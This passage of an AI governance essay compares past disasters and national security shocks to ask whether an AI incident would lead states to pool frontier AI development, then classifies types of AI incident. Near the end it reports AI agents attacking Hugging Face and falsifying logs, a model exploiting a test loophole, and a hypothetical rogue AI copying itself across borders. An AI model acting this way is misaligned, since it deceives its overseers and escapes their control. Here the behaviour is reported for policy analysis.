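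The Fukushima accident did not lead to a new treaty, partly because the Chernobyl treaties already existed. Most of the fallout also landed in Japan or the Pacific, so other countries had less to complain about. In 2013 Switzerland did propose amending the 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety so that countries would have to bring old plants closer to the safety standards for new ones. The United States and others opposed this, and in 2015 the members settled for a non-binding declaration. Supporters of the amendment had a recent disaster, a ready text and a suitable institution, but too few countries wanted to be obliged to make expensive changes to their reactors.

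Germany went much further on its own. Angela Merkel's government had extended the lives of the country's reactors only a few months before Fukushima. Within days of the accident, it suspended the extension and shut the oldest plants. By the end of June, parliament had voted to close every reactor by 2022. An energy crisis delayed the last three closures until April 2023.

After Fukushima, Merkel's government decided to phase out nuclear power, although the accident had done Germany no physical damage. Germany had a strong anti-nuclear movement, and an earlier government had passed a phase-out law in 2002, so Merkel was partly returning to an old policy. She did not need other governments to agree, and France continued to get most of its electricity from nuclear power. A frightened government could similarly ban frontier AI development at home after an accident abroad, but this would do little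 to slow the AI race unless the country was home to a leading developer.

### What governments agreed on ozone and banks

The most demanding environmental agreement among these cases concerned CFCs, chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans. Two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, argued in 1974 that CFCs would destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. In May 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica. In September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required industrialised countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Later amendments turned the cuts into a phase-out.

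The hole probably mattered less than this sequence suggests. Governments had already signed a general convention on ozone in March 1985, before the scientists published their report. When negotiators finished the protocol, researchers had not yet proved that CFCs caused the hole. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later wrote that negotiators had disregarded the hole for this reason. It may still have increased public pressure.

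The chemical industry's change of position also helped. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, began to support international limits in 1986, when it hoped to sell substitutes. The protocol also restricted trade with countries that stayed out, which gave them a reason to join. Frontier AI has no obvious substitute that would give a state the same economic and military advantages. Companies that make safer AI products might welcome some restrictions, but most would lose a great deal if a joint project took over all frontier development.

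After the financial crisis, governments strengthened rules they already had. The leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, met within two months of Lehman's collapse in September 2008. In April 2009 they created the Financial Stability Board from an existing forum. By the end of 2010 the Basel Committee, a group of bank supervisors, had published Basel III, which requires banks to hold more capital against losses.

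Wilkinson and colleagues use the 2008 financial crisis as their main example of a successful response. They argue that all the major economies suffered bank failures and frozen credit at the same time, and that officials understood how the panic was spreading. Central banks and finance ministries could also act quickly, without waiting for the usual political process. The claim that every major economy suffered in this way is too strong, since China's banks came through fairly well. Poorer countries suffered from the crisis but had little influence over the new rules.

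One of the reforms resembles a capability threshold for AI. Regulators score how much damage a bank's failure would do to the world economy, and banks above a certain score face closer supervision and extra capital requirements. But neither the board nor the Basel Committee can force a government to comply. Each country has to adopt Basel III in its own rules, and more than 15 years after Lehman's collapse, American regulators were still working on the last parts. The reforms did not change who owned the banks or stop them from competing.

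### WannaCry

WannaCry, a program that locked people's files and demanded payment, infected more than 200,000 computers within a day in May 2017. It disrupted over a third of the trusts that run hospitals in England's National Health Service and cost the service £92 million. Wilkinson and colleagues put the worldwide cost at about $8 billion. An independent researcher stopped the spread by buying a domain name that the program was contacting. Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw it exploited two months earlier, but many organisations had not installed it.

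After WannaCry, Britain centralised its handling of cyber emergencies. Very little changed internationally, which Wilkinson and colleagues attribute to the lack of an institution with jurisdiction. They also think the attack helped clarify that hospitals and other essential services should be off limits to state hackers. However, UN experts had already agreed a similar rule in 2015, and their successors failed to agree a new report in June 2017, a month after the attack.

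A new institution might not have solved the problem, because governments want to use software flaws for spying and sabotage. The WannaCry attackers exploited a flaw that the US National Security Agency had reportedly found and kept secret until someone leaked it. The United States and Britain publicly blamed North Korea that December. Of these cases, WannaCry most resembles an AI cyber incident, and it produced the least international agreement.

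### COVID-19 and the argument from failure

COVID-19 is the strongest counterexample to the idea that disasters bring governments together. Official figures record more than 7 million deaths, and Wilkinson and colleagues cite estimates of the true toll ranging from 19 to 36 million. Every major power had a reason to prevent another pandemic, but governments competed for vaccines and quarrelled over whether the virus had come from animals or a laboratory in Wuhan.

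The WHO's members amended their health regulations in 2024 and adopted the Pandemic Agreement in May 2025. By then the United States had announced it was leaving the organisation, and it later rejected the amended regulations.

Countries cannot sign the adopted agreement until the WHO's members also adopt an annex on sharing samples of dangerous pathogens and the vaccines and treatments developed from them. It then takes effect only after 60 countries ratify it. In March 2026, more than six years after the WHO declared an emergency, members were still negotiating the annex. Under the planned system, participating manufacturers would be asked to make 20 per cent of their production available to the WHO in a pandemic, at least half of it as a donation. The agreement states that it gives the WHO no power to order lockdowns or vaccinations.

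*Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much* (2022), by the AI safety researcher Nate Soares, treats COVID-19 as a practice run for AI. Soares looks at gain-of-function research, in which scientists alter a pathogen in ways that can make it more dangerous. He thought a ban should have been fairly easy after such a damaging pandemic, because few people had a strong stake in the research and governments funded much of it. Yet campaigners had achieved "approximately nothing". AI companies have far more money at stake, and the case for expecting catastrophe is more abstract. Soares concludes that people who rely on a warning shot must explain why governments would listen to good advice next time.

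Daniel Kokotajlo, who also works on AI risk, replied that COVID-19 is one example and not overwhelmingly strong evidence. Governments are large and inconsistent, so they may handle a hard problem well after failing at an easier one. He suggested about a 10 per cent chance of a sane response to AI risk, and said that examples of governments succeeding at something harder than COVID-19 would strengthen his argument. He tentatively offered the ban on biological weapons as one, though the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme after signing it.

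Another commenter proposed nuclear non-proliferation, which is a better example because many governments had strong reasons to want the bomb. But non-proliferation succeeded partly because the two superpowers wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb and could put pressure on them. The US and China might use the same methods to keep smaller countries out of frontier AI, without pooling their own programmes. Kaj Sotala recalled the researcher Anders Sandberg saying, in a summary of past bans, that things are "easy to ban as long as nobody really wants to have them". This describes CFCs reasonably well once substitutes were in sight, but it doesn't describe frontier AI.

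Soares's strongest wording about gain-of-function research also looks premature now. The New Atlantis' *How Virologists Lost the Gain-of-Function Debate* describes Donald Trump preparing a crackdown on virology. In May 2025 he signed an order to end American funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in China and some other countries, and to suspend it at home while officials wrote new rules. So the pandemic did help produce restrictions, but five years later and in one country, which fits Soares's doubts about a global ban.

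Some researchers replied that they had never expected much from governments. They hoped a warning shot would persuade AI companies to put more work into safety. This extra work could reduce the danger without bringing states closer to a joint project.

### Which conditions seem to matter

Some writers on AI governance have compared most of these cases and found five conditions that help a shock lead to an international agreement: a capable institution already in place, a clear cause, harm that crosses borders, a ready solution, and political incentives that favour cooperation.

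Wilkinson and colleagues think the response to the financial crisis met four conditions: the harm was symmetric, suitable institutions existed, people understood what was happening, and a few officials had the authority to act. Their list and the longer one both include existing institutions and a clear cause. Their condition on harm is slightly narrower, since damage can cross a border without hitting every major power equally. The longer list adds favourable politics and a ready solution, such as the draft agreements that Wilkinson and colleagues want, but it leaves out concentrated authority.

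Chernobyl fits the requirement for cross-border harm much better than the one for symmetric harm, because the Soviet Union suffered far more than any other country and the United States hardly suffered at all. The ozone agreement fits neither list well, because scientists had not yet explained the ozone hole when it was signed. The conditions are also of little use for predicting how demanding an agreement will be. They were mostly in place after Chernobyl, yet the first result was only a duty to notify other countries of a nuclear accident.

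An AI disaster would probably meet some of these conditions. A failure could spread through shared software to many countries within hours. But no institution yet has the standing in AI that the IAEA had in nuclear energy in 1986. Several governments have AI safety or security institutes that test advanced systems, and Wilkinson and colleagues want to give them formal roles in a crisis. The international network connecting them began in 2024 without China.

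The cause of an AI disaster could also be harder to establish. Sweden could identify a reactor accident from an air filter, but the best evidence about an AI failure would probably be held by the company that built the system. Other governments might have to trust that company, or the state that regulates it. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend better emergency channels between companies and governments, which would help if governments shared what they learned with rivals.

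Concentrated authority would help more with emergency measures than with pooling AI development. A central bank can decide overnight to lend to banks, and an American president could probably order some immediate restrictions on AI companies. Handing the companies' research to an international body would take much longer.

None of these conditions has been rigorously tested. Both comparisons use a handful of famous cases, and the conditions were identified after the outcomes were known. Five conditions that can each be present or absent give 32 combinations, far more than seven cases could cover. "Favourable politics" is especially hard to judge independently of the outcome, because the clearest sign of it is that governments reached an agreement.

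The cases also influenced one another. Guidelines written after Three Mile Island helped negotiators after Chernobyl, and the Chernobyl treaties reduced the need for new ones after Fukushima. The cases also leave out less famous disasters, such as the 1984 gas leak at an American-owned pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people without leading to a comparably quick treaty. The wider study of natural hazards in 85 countries found no sign that worse disasters led to more reform, which is another reason not to generalise from the successes. The conditions are still plausible and useful as a list of things to prepare, but they can't support a numerical forecast.

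### What states kept for themselves

None of these shocks led governments to transfer a strategic industry to joint ownership. After Chernobyl, each country kept its reactors and its right to build more. The financial reforms left banks under national supervision, and the Pandemic Agreement leaves vaccine factories with their owners. Even the Montreal Protocol, which eventually eliminated most of the global market for ozone-depleting chemicals, let chemical companies develop and sell the replacements.

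Most of these industries were also less important to military power than frontier AI may become. Civilian nuclear power had links to weapons, but the Chernobyl conventions avoided them. If governments would not pool these industries after a disaster, they would probably be even more reluctant to pool one they expected to decide the balance of power. A sufficiently frightening AI disaster might overcome that reluctance, but none of these disasters did.

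## Shocks that states answered with national programmes and emergency powers

After Fukushima, Germany gave up its nuclear power. The United States instead built up its own strength in response to the first Soviet atomic test in 1949, the launch of Sputnik in 1957, and the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001. The Soviet test and satellite did no damage in America, but they alarmed people by showing what a rival could do, and an AI incident might do the same.

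| Shock | First major measure | What Washington built | What it turned down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet atomic test, announced 23 September 1949 | Decision to develop the hydrogen bomb, after about 4 months | A larger weapons programme and, in 1952, a second weapons laboratory | A public promise not to build the bomb, or talks with Moscow first |
| Sputnik, 4 October 1957 | A new military research agency, after about 4 months | That agency, then NASA | Military control of all space work |
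| Attacks of 11 September 2001 | Authority to use military force, after 7 days | Wider surveillance powers and the Department of Homeland Security | A narrower surveillance law, and NATO command of the first campaign in Afghanistan |

### The hydrogen bomb decision

*In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989) traces the idea of a hydrogen bomb, or "Super", to a lunch in early 1942 at which the physicists Edward Teller and Enrico Fermi discussed it. Los Alamos gave it low priority for the rest of the war. The Soviet test gave the bomb's supporters a reason to demand a crash programme.

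The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which ran the American nuclear programme, asked its scientific advisers what to do. The General Advisory Committee (1949), chaired by Oppenheimer, met on 29 and 30 October. It judged that a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing a hydrogen bomb within five years, and warned that only the difficulty of delivering the bomb would limit its power. None of the eight members present supported a high-priority programme. Six wanted the United States to promise unconditionally not to build the bomb. Fermi and Isidor Rabi preferred to invite other countries to join a pledge. They thought a pledge might work even without inspectors, because existing instruments would probably detect a test and the United States could retaliate against a violator with its atomic bombs.

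The committee supported other kinds of national build-up. The same report called for more work on battlefield atomic weapons and an urgent study of how to make more bomb material.

*Development of a “Super” Bomb* (Lilienthal, 1949) gave Truman the divided views of the five AEC commissioners. Three opposed developing the bomb at that time. One of them, Henry Smyth, thought the Soviet test had made the Baruch Plan obsolete and wanted new negotiations. The other two, Gordon Dean and Lewis Strauss, wanted to approach Moscow secretly about international control and develop the bomb if that failed. Dean argued that publicly renouncing the bomb would give the Soviet Union a potential monopoly.

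The Joint Chiefs of Staff disagreed with the scientists. In a memorandum that the U.S. State Department later published, they judged that the military arguments "decisively outweigh" any social, psychological or moral objections. When a reporter asked Truman on 19 January 1950 whether he was considering direct negotiations with Russia on the hydrogen bomb, he answered only "No", according to the transcript at the Truman Library (1950).

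On 31 January a committee of Lilienthal, Acheson (by then secretary of state) and the defence secretary, Louis Johnson, recommended going ahead at least as far as a test. Truman agreed in a seven-minute meeting. Galison and Bernstein consider the decision virtually inevitable by then, given Truman's own inclinations, pressure from Congress and his respect for Acheson. In *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb*, Truman (1950) promised that the work would continue "until a satisfactory plan for international control of atomic energy is achieved". Like the McMahon Act, the statement presented a national programme as a stopgap, but no such plan followed.

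The programme soon grew. On 10 March Truman secretly ordered preparations to produce the bomb before anyone knew whether it would work. One reason was the discovery that Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked at Los Alamos, had spied for the Soviet Union. In July, after the Korean War had begun, Truman asked Congress for another $260 million for AEC plants.

### Sputnik

Sputnik was formally part of an international project. According to NASA, both superpowers had pledged in 1955 to launch scientific satellites for the International Geophysical Year, a joint study of the Earth that ran from July 1957 to the end of 1958. This did little to reassure Americans, who knew that a rocket able to launch a satellite might also carry a warhead to their cities.

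Eisenhower was slow to share the alarm. According to a NASA history of the agency's origins, the Pentagon official Donald Quarles told the Senate that the United States had not sped up its rocket programmes since Sputnik because it did not need to. Lyndon Johnson, who ran the hearings, accused the administration of complacency. The hearings included 73 witnesses and kept the subject in the news for weeks. When Republican leaders discussed a quick Moon shot in February 1958, Eisenhower said he would rather have a good Redstone missile, since "we didn't have any enemies on the moon".

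On 7 February the Defense Department set up the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA). Eisenhower's advisers were meanwhile deciding who should run civilian space research. They considered ARPA, the AEC, an entirely new agency, and the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), a civilian body that had studied flight for four decades. One argument against ARPA was that military secrecy might get in the way of international scientific programmes, but all four options were American, and no adviser appears to have suggested an international agency. Eisenhower chose to build on the NACA. NASA opened on 1 October 1958, almost a year after Sputnik, with 8,240 staff, of whom 8,000 came from the NACA.

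In September 1963, after the test ban had improved relations, Kennedy proposed a joint American and Soviet expedition to the Moon. The Soviet government did not take up the offer, and Congress barred NASA from spending money on such a mission without congressional approval. By then each country had its own programme, with contractors and politicians who wanted to keep it.

### The attacks of September 2001

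Within a week of the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress authorised the president to use force against those responsible, and George W. Bush signed the measure. The USA PATRIOT Act, which became law on 26 October, widened the government's surveillance powers. Officials had wanted some of these powers for years. A House of Representatives committee had unanimously approved a narrower bill, but the House leadership replaced it with one closer to what the administration had asked for. In 2003 a new Department of Homeland Security brought together 22 existing agencies.

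NATO invoked its mutual defence clause for the first time the day after the 11 September attacks. The United States accepted contributions from individual allies but kept command of the opening campaign in Afghanistan.

### Why governments reached for national measures

Securitization theory, which Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out most fully in 1998, describes how an issue comes to be handled outside ordinary politics. Someone with authority declares that the issue threatens the survival of something people value. If the audience accepts this, the government can justify measures it could not otherwise take, such as emergency spending or tighter secrecy.

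Whether states pool development depends a lot on whose survival people think is at stake. Fermi and Rabi called the hydrogen bomb "a danger to humanity as a whole", while Truman's statement began with his duty to defend the country against any possible aggressor. Both descriptions were reasonable, but theirs was a reason to seek an agreement and Truman's was a reason to build an American bomb. Buzan and his co-authors thought that claims on behalf of a nation or state usually succeed more easily than those on behalf of humanity, partly because people already feel loyal to their own country and compare it with rivals. Their theory is less helpful for predicting which claim an audience will accept, and it is easy to apply after the fact.

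National agencies also had money, staff and legal powers before each shock. The AEC already owned laboratories, and one argument for ARPA was that it could take on space work with very little new legislation. After an AI disaster, an American president could turn to the armed forces, the intelligence agencies and the Defense Production Act, which lets the government require companies to fill its orders first. A joint project between states would start without such money, staff or powers.

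Leaders may also gain support through a "rally", a short-lived rise in popularity after a dramatic international event. Bush's approval rating in Gallup's polls went from 51 per cent just before the attacks to 90 per cent within two weeks. This is the most famous rally, but it is very unusual. John Oneal and Anna Lillian Bryan, who studied American foreign policy crises between 1950 and 1985, found an average gain of less than two percentage points. Eisenhower's rating fell in the months after Sputnik, though a recession was partly responsible. The political scientist Richard Brody argued that rallies depend on opposition politicians holding back their criticism, and Johnson used his hearings to voice it.

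A leader can also benefit from acting with other states. John Mueller, whose 1970 article began this line of research, counted summits with the Soviet Union as rally events, along with Sputnik and Soviet atomic tests. A president could therefore hope for a boost in approval from announcing talks on a joint AI project. But talks take time to arrange and may fail in public, whereas a president can announce a national programme on the evening of the disaster.

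American opinion in 1950 was more open to an agreement with Moscow than Truman's decision suggests. Galison and Bernstein cite a poll from around the time of his announcement in which 73 per cent approved of trying to build the hydrogen bomb and 18 per cent did not. About half also wanted to seek an agreement with Moscow first. By March, 68 per cent wanted to try for international control before going ahead, although more than three-fifths expected the attempt to fail. Truman secretly ordered preparations for production that same month.

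Secrecy made that gap possible. On the day of his decision, Truman forbade the release of any more official information about the bomb without his approval. The AEC then told its employees and consultants not to discuss even the unclassified science. Robert Bacher, a former commissioner, thought the lack of reliable information had ruled out sensible debate. In October 2001 Bush secretly authorised the National Security Agency to intercept some communications without warrants, and the public learned of it only in 2005. After an AI incident, similar secrecy could hide a new national programme from voters and keep other governments from learning what went wrong.

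### The Security Council's three-minute meeting

The attacks of September 2001 also produced the fastest binding international response of any shock considered so far. On 28 September, 17 days later, the UN Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1373 in a three-minute meeting. The United Nations' *Security Council Unanimously Adopts Wide-Ranging Anti-Terrorism Resolution* (2001) gives the full text. Every state had to criminalise the financing of terrorism, freeze terrorists' assets without delay, refuse them safe haven and help other countries investigate. Each was to report its progress to a new Counter-Terrorism Committee within 90 days.

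The Council acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which makes its decisions binding on all members. The Washington Institute noted that Chapter VII also let the Council punish states that did not comply, with economic sanctions or even force. States did not have to negotiate a treaty, because an international body already had the legal power to act, as national agencies had after the other shocks.

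All five permanent members had reasons to agree. None defended al-Qaeda, and Russia and China were fighting armed groups they described as terrorists. The resolution did not define terrorism, which made it easier to adopt and let governments apply it to their own opponents. It also left each state to carry out the duties through its own laws. In November the Council asked the committee to explore ways of helping states comply, including model laws (UN Security Council, *Measures to eliminate international terrorism*, 2001). By early 2003, however, the permanent members were bitterly divided over Iraq.

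The Security Council could in principle respond to a rogue AI, one acting outside anyone's control, as it did to al-Qaeda. If a system were copying itself between countries and paying for its own computers, no government would obviously gain by protecting it. The Council could order every state to cut off its money and computing, warn others of its movements and share technical evidence. Much of Resolution 1373 would need little rewriting. This depends on governments believing that the system was out of control, and a state with a veto might use it if it suspected a rival of directing the system.

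But no major power wanted an al-Qaeda of its own, while several might want an obedient version of the AI. It therefore matters whether governments mainly see an AI incident as a danger to everyone or as evidence of a power that a rival might seize. They could see a system that broke into banks around the world as both. The hydrogen bomb was also seen both ways. In 1944, Vannevar Bush and James Conant hoped that the prospect of such a bomb would persuade American leaders to consider international control. Five years later, many officials thought the same prospect made it urgent to build one first.

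Even a shared enemy might not lead states to pool frontier AI development. In 2004 the UN Security Council passed Resolution 1540, which obliges every state to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other non-state groups but did not require the nuclear powers to give up their own weapons. A similar resolution on AI could ban private or uncontrolled frontier systems everywhere and leave the American and Chinese governments free to build theirs.

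### Whether a national programme might be safer

Some people would see a national programme as the better outcome. A government could take over its leading AI companies without waiting for a treaty, which would end the race between them and give fewer people access to the most dangerous systems. If the country was far ahead of its rivals, it could slow down without losing its lead. Eisenhower's handling of Sputnik suggests that a leader can start a national programme and still resist demands to rush.

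Dean's objection to renouncing the hydrogen bomb would apply to AI as well, since a state that holds back may leave the field to someone else. The Soviet record partly supports him. According to sakharov.space, a group that included the physicist Andrei Sakharov began designing a hydrogen bomb in June 1948, 19 months before Truman's decision. Sakharov wrote in his memoirs that Soviet leaders would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness.

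The usual objection to a national programme is that it provokes rivals. All five AEC commissioners, including the two who were prepared to build the hydrogen bomb, agreed that the arms race would intensify "in a new way" if both countries went ahead. The American decision in 1950 clearly did not start the Soviet programme, so it is weak evidence that restraint would have prevented a race. But provocation could matter more with AI. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is yet set on racing to superintelligence, and if they are right, an American emergency programme might persuade it to race.

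Holding back may also have been less risky in 1950 than it would be with AI. The physicist Herbert York, who had directed the second American weapons laboratory, judged in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that the committee's advice had been basically correct. The United States had a large stock of atomic bombs to fall back on and a good chance of detecting a Soviet test. A government that paused its AI programme might have no comparable deterrent, and software, unlike a bomb test, produces no fallout that other countries could detect.

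Dean and Strauss had proposed a middle course: the United States would start building the hydrogen bomb only after Moscow had turned down secret talks. Truman never tried it. A frightened government could make the same kind of offer about AI, with a short deadline. Smyth favoured starting from restraint because he thought a decision to hold back was easier to reverse than one to go ahead at full speed, and that reasoning would still apply.

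## How the type of AI incident would shape the response

The Soviet Union's launch of Sputnik led the United States to build national programmes, while the September 11 attacks, which no major power defended, led the UN Security Council to impose obligations on every state. The response to an AI incident may likewise depend as much on who or what seems to have caused it as on how much harm it does.

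### Eight criteria for a useful warning

On 4 August 2026 the MIRI Technical Governance Team, part of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published the essay *Warning shots for AI existential risk*. It judges possible incidents by eight criteria, most of which concern how people would see the event:

- Likely: the event is plausible, given what people know now.
- Timely: it happens while governments can still prevent something worse.
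- Visceral: people notice it and it makes an impression.
- Sudden: the harm arrives quickly enough for a society to experience it as a single moment.
- Unexpected: it falls well outside what observers thought plausible, since otherwise they may dismiss it as bad luck.
- Attributed to AI: people believe that progress in AI played a real part, whether or not it did.
- Producing backlash: people turn against further AI development, instead of asking for more AI to protect them.
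- Met by an available response: a worked-out and legitimate policy exists, with advocates in a position to push it.

A pandemic would easily be visceral, sudden and unexpected, but it would do badly on other criteria. A severe one could exhaust governments while hardly slowing AI development. People might also never agree that AI was involved. The origin of COVID-19 is still in dispute, and a pathogen designed with AI might look no different from a natural one. The best evidence might be an AI company's records, which the company may not have kept, may prefer to hide or may be unable to connect to the outbreak. Even a proven link might not produce a backlash, because doctors would probably be using AI to fight the same disease.

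Military uses of AI are less likely to lead states to pool frontier development. Armies have adopted AI gradually and often in secret. The American Maven Smart System, which uses AI to speed up targeting, dates from 2017 and has an estimated 80,000 users. Armed robots facing a crowd at home would be more shocking, but people might blame the manufacturer or the police instead of frontier AI. Ukraine's General Staff credits robots with reducing casualties by up to 30 per cent, and a public that sees machines destroyed in place of soldiers is likely to want more machines.

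Attacks on infrastructure are somewhat more likely to lead states to pool AI development, because people feel them directly and investigators can sometimes see that AI was involved. People remember these attacks for the disruption to daily life. A ransom attack on the Colonial Pipeline in 2021 led to fuel shortages and panic buying in the American south-east, and it became far better known than a more sophisticated attack in 2015 that cut off power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours. But such attacks are becoming familiar. Hackers disrupted water utilities in Minnesota in July 2026, and nobody has confirmed whether they used AI. According to the essay, most of the anger would probably turn into demand for AI defences.

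The MIRI Technical Governance Team leaves the last criterion out of these comparisons, arguing that a policy's readiness has little to do with the particular incident. That is doubtful for international measures. In a pandemic, the World Health Organization and its regulations would already be in place, and in a bank panic, central banks could draw on their experience of emergency lending. Governments have had much less practice with AI systems that escape control.

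The essay's judgements also reflect its authors' preference for a halt. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, sets out the team's proposal for a treaty that would stop dangerous advances in AI and preserve access to today's safe applications. By that standard, an incident that led only to safer laboratories would have failed as a warning. The backlash criterion also suits a halt better than it suits pooling, because an international AI monopoly would go on developing frontier AI, and a public that had turned against the technology might not want its government to pay for it.

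### Seven types compared

The essay does not apply its criteria to an AI system that escapes control, and leaves that for later work. The table also covers that case and shows what governments would probably do first. Its entries are judgements, since most of these incidents have not happened on a large scale.

| Incident | Who people would probably blame | Who would take charge | Measure nearest to hand |
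|---|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted pandemic | The attackers, if anyone finds them, and perhaps the AI company | Health ministries and the WHO, then intelligence agencies | Vaccines, checks on orders for synthetic DNA, tighter access to AI for biology |
| Attack on infrastructure | Criminals or a hostile state | Cybersecurity agencies, or the armed forces if a state did it | Repairs, stronger defences, limits on who may use the best hacking models |
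| Financial failure | The banks or funds that used the AI, and their supplier | Central banks and financial regulators | Emergency lending and trading halts |
| Military AI error between rivals | The other side | Defence ministries and heads of government | A hotline call, then rules on human control |
| Loss of control in one firm | The firm | The firm's own government | An investigation, then rules on testing and reporting |
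| Loss of control across borders | The developer, and perhaps its home state | No obvious body | Shared alerts and a coordinated shutdown |
| Capability jump without harm | Nobody, or whichever country is ahead | Security and trade officials | Access limits, export controls, talks between governments |

### When people use AI to cause harm

If a terrorist group used AI to make a pathogen, the public would have people to blame. Governments would try to catch them, keep the same tools away from others and prepare better for the next outbreak. AI companies can help by checking their customers and refusing dangerous requests, while continuing to build more capable systems. *Will there be warning shots?*, from If Anyone Builds It, imagines companies responding to such an attack by arguing that the danger had always been AI in the wrong hands, and that they must now hurry to build better AI to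 defend against pandemics. After finding hackers using its Claude model in 2025, Anthropic similarly argued that the abilities that made the model useful to them also made it crucial for cyber defence.

Misuse could still lead to an international agreement like Resolution 1540 that kept the most dangerous systems from private groups without restricting the leading states' own programmes. The pressure for such an agreement would be strongest if the attackers had used a model whose weights anyone could download, because no company could then withdraw it. Governments might decide to control who may train such models.

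Financial officials would probably keep control of the response to a financial failure. In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, automated trading helped send American share prices down about 9 per cent, and prices recovered most of the loss within half an hour. Regulators approved trading halts for individual shares in June, before they had agreed on the cause. They published their main explanation at the end of September, and in 2015 American prosecutors also charged a trader over the crash, who had worked from his home near London. The regulators changed the rules for markets, not for the development of trading software.

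AI might cause a larger failure if many banks relied on the same model and it misled them all at once. EU rules already require financial firms to treat computer failures with the same root cause as one incident, so regulators might spot the common supplier fairly quickly. However, the more the banks depended on the model, the more it would cost to switch off and the more attractive a quick patch would look.

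### When a rival is involved

A state attacked by a rival using AI would want to be able to defend itself and retaliate. Pooling would mean letting the attacker take part in its frontier AI development. Its armed forces could cite the attack as proof that they needed better AI, and anyone who proposed restraint would have to explain why the attacker would also hold back. The attack would probably come during a wider confrontation, when people would be angrier with the enemy than with the technology.

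An error is different, in principle, because neither government wanted it. UNIDIR (2023), the UN's disarmament research institute, includes miscalculation and escalation among the dangers of military AI. A system might mistake an exercise for an attack, for example, and the other side might respond before anyone had checked. The most readily available measures concern human control of weapons. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Responsible AI in Nuclear Domain* (2025), 60 countries affirmed the principle of human control over nuclear command at a conference in Seoul in September 2024. They included the United States, Britain and France, but not China or Russia. Two months later, the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. A frightening error might persuade them to extend the rule to other weapons, which would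 require them to give up far less than pooling would.

If a military AI system fires by mistake, it may be hard to persuade the victim that it was an error, because a government that fired on purpose might say the same thing. *Artificial Intelligence and the prohibition on the use of force* (Buchan, 2026) examines how intention and causation bear on the legal ban on force. Civilian reporting systems may be little help, because they often leave out military AI. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) tested a set of rules for deciding which AI incidents need an international response. Because the rules followed the exemptions in existing law, they excluded a case of military targeting at the second step, before anyone had assessed the harm.

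A sudden jump in capability can alarm a rival even if nobody is hurt. When American and Chinese officials met in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese side treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the two governments discussed reviving the idea of an emergency channel because both were alarmed by Mythos, an Anthropic model with unprecedented hacking abilities. Jake Sullivan, Joe Biden's national security adviser, warned that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap.

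In June, according to the news digest X-Risk Daily (2026), the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign access to its two most capable models. So advances by the same company seem to have encouraged talks with China and, a month later, stricter national control. A government may want both to warn a rival about dangerous AI and to keep the best AI from it. A jump in capabilities that causes no harm therefore gives states only a weak reason to pool development, because the leading state sees how much it would be giving up while the others see how far behind they are.

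### When one company loses control

If an AI system escapes its operators' control but does its damage inside one country, the company is the obvious culprit and its own government has the power to act. Some of the necessary law already exists. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives companies two days to report an incident that seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure, and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. A government could shorten the deadlines or add inspections without needing other countries to agree.

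Existing laws are weaker on near misses. Gomez and colleagues found that the EU's AI Act and California's law on frontier AI mostly require reports only after harm has occurred. In California, even the theft of a model's weights must be reported only if it leads to death, injury or damage to property. One exception is a system that deceives its own developer to get around its controls, which must be reported even if it causes no harm. An accident that exposed these gaps would give legislators specific problems to fix, which is another reason to expect domestic reform first.

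Other countries could dismiss the failure as somebody else's problem, as people in China have done with some American failures. According to The Korea Times' *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026), Beijing has dismissed some American warnings as "fearmongering". Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, wondered whether Chinese systems were advanced enough to run into such risks and suggested that Chinese developers might need to speed up to feel them.

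That attitude could change if a Chinese company had an accident. An American security firm has reported that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, exploited a loophole in its test environment. China's official AI safety framework of September 2026 also warns that AI's progress could accelerate beyond human control. Similar accidents in both countries would make it harder for either government to blame the other's companies, but the two governments could still respond with separate domestic rules.

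### Why AI incidents are hard to attribute

All of this assumes that people know what type of incident they are facing, but with AI they may not, and the type may seem to change as evidence comes in. A power cut might look like an equipment fault, then a crime, then a foreign attack, before anyone suspects an AI system acting without orders. Each explanation would put a different agency in charge, and the first agency might not share its evidence.

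It can be hard to tell whether AI made a difference, because an attacker may use it for a small part of a plan that would have worked anyway. Gomez and colleagues make AI's involvement the first filter in their rules, so an incident may never reach the international level if nobody can show that AI was involved. Their rules worked best on sudden, severe incidents in which they could trace AI's part through one chain of events.

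Another difficulty is that the company responsible usually holds the records. MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) reports that outside researchers investigating the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face reached major findings only after OpenAI, whose agents had carried out the attack, supplied more complete data. The material included about 1,300 very long transcripts, and the AI agents that helped to analyse them repeatedly left out evidence and were overconfident. OpenAI was cooperating with researchers it knew. A Chinese investigator asking an American company for the same records, or an American investigator asking a Chinese company, would probably get much less.

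The system may also tamper with the evidence. According to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, which cites Reuters, the agents in the Hugging Face attack tried to hide their actions by falsifying logs. A foreign government might then wonder whether the AI or the company had altered the records.

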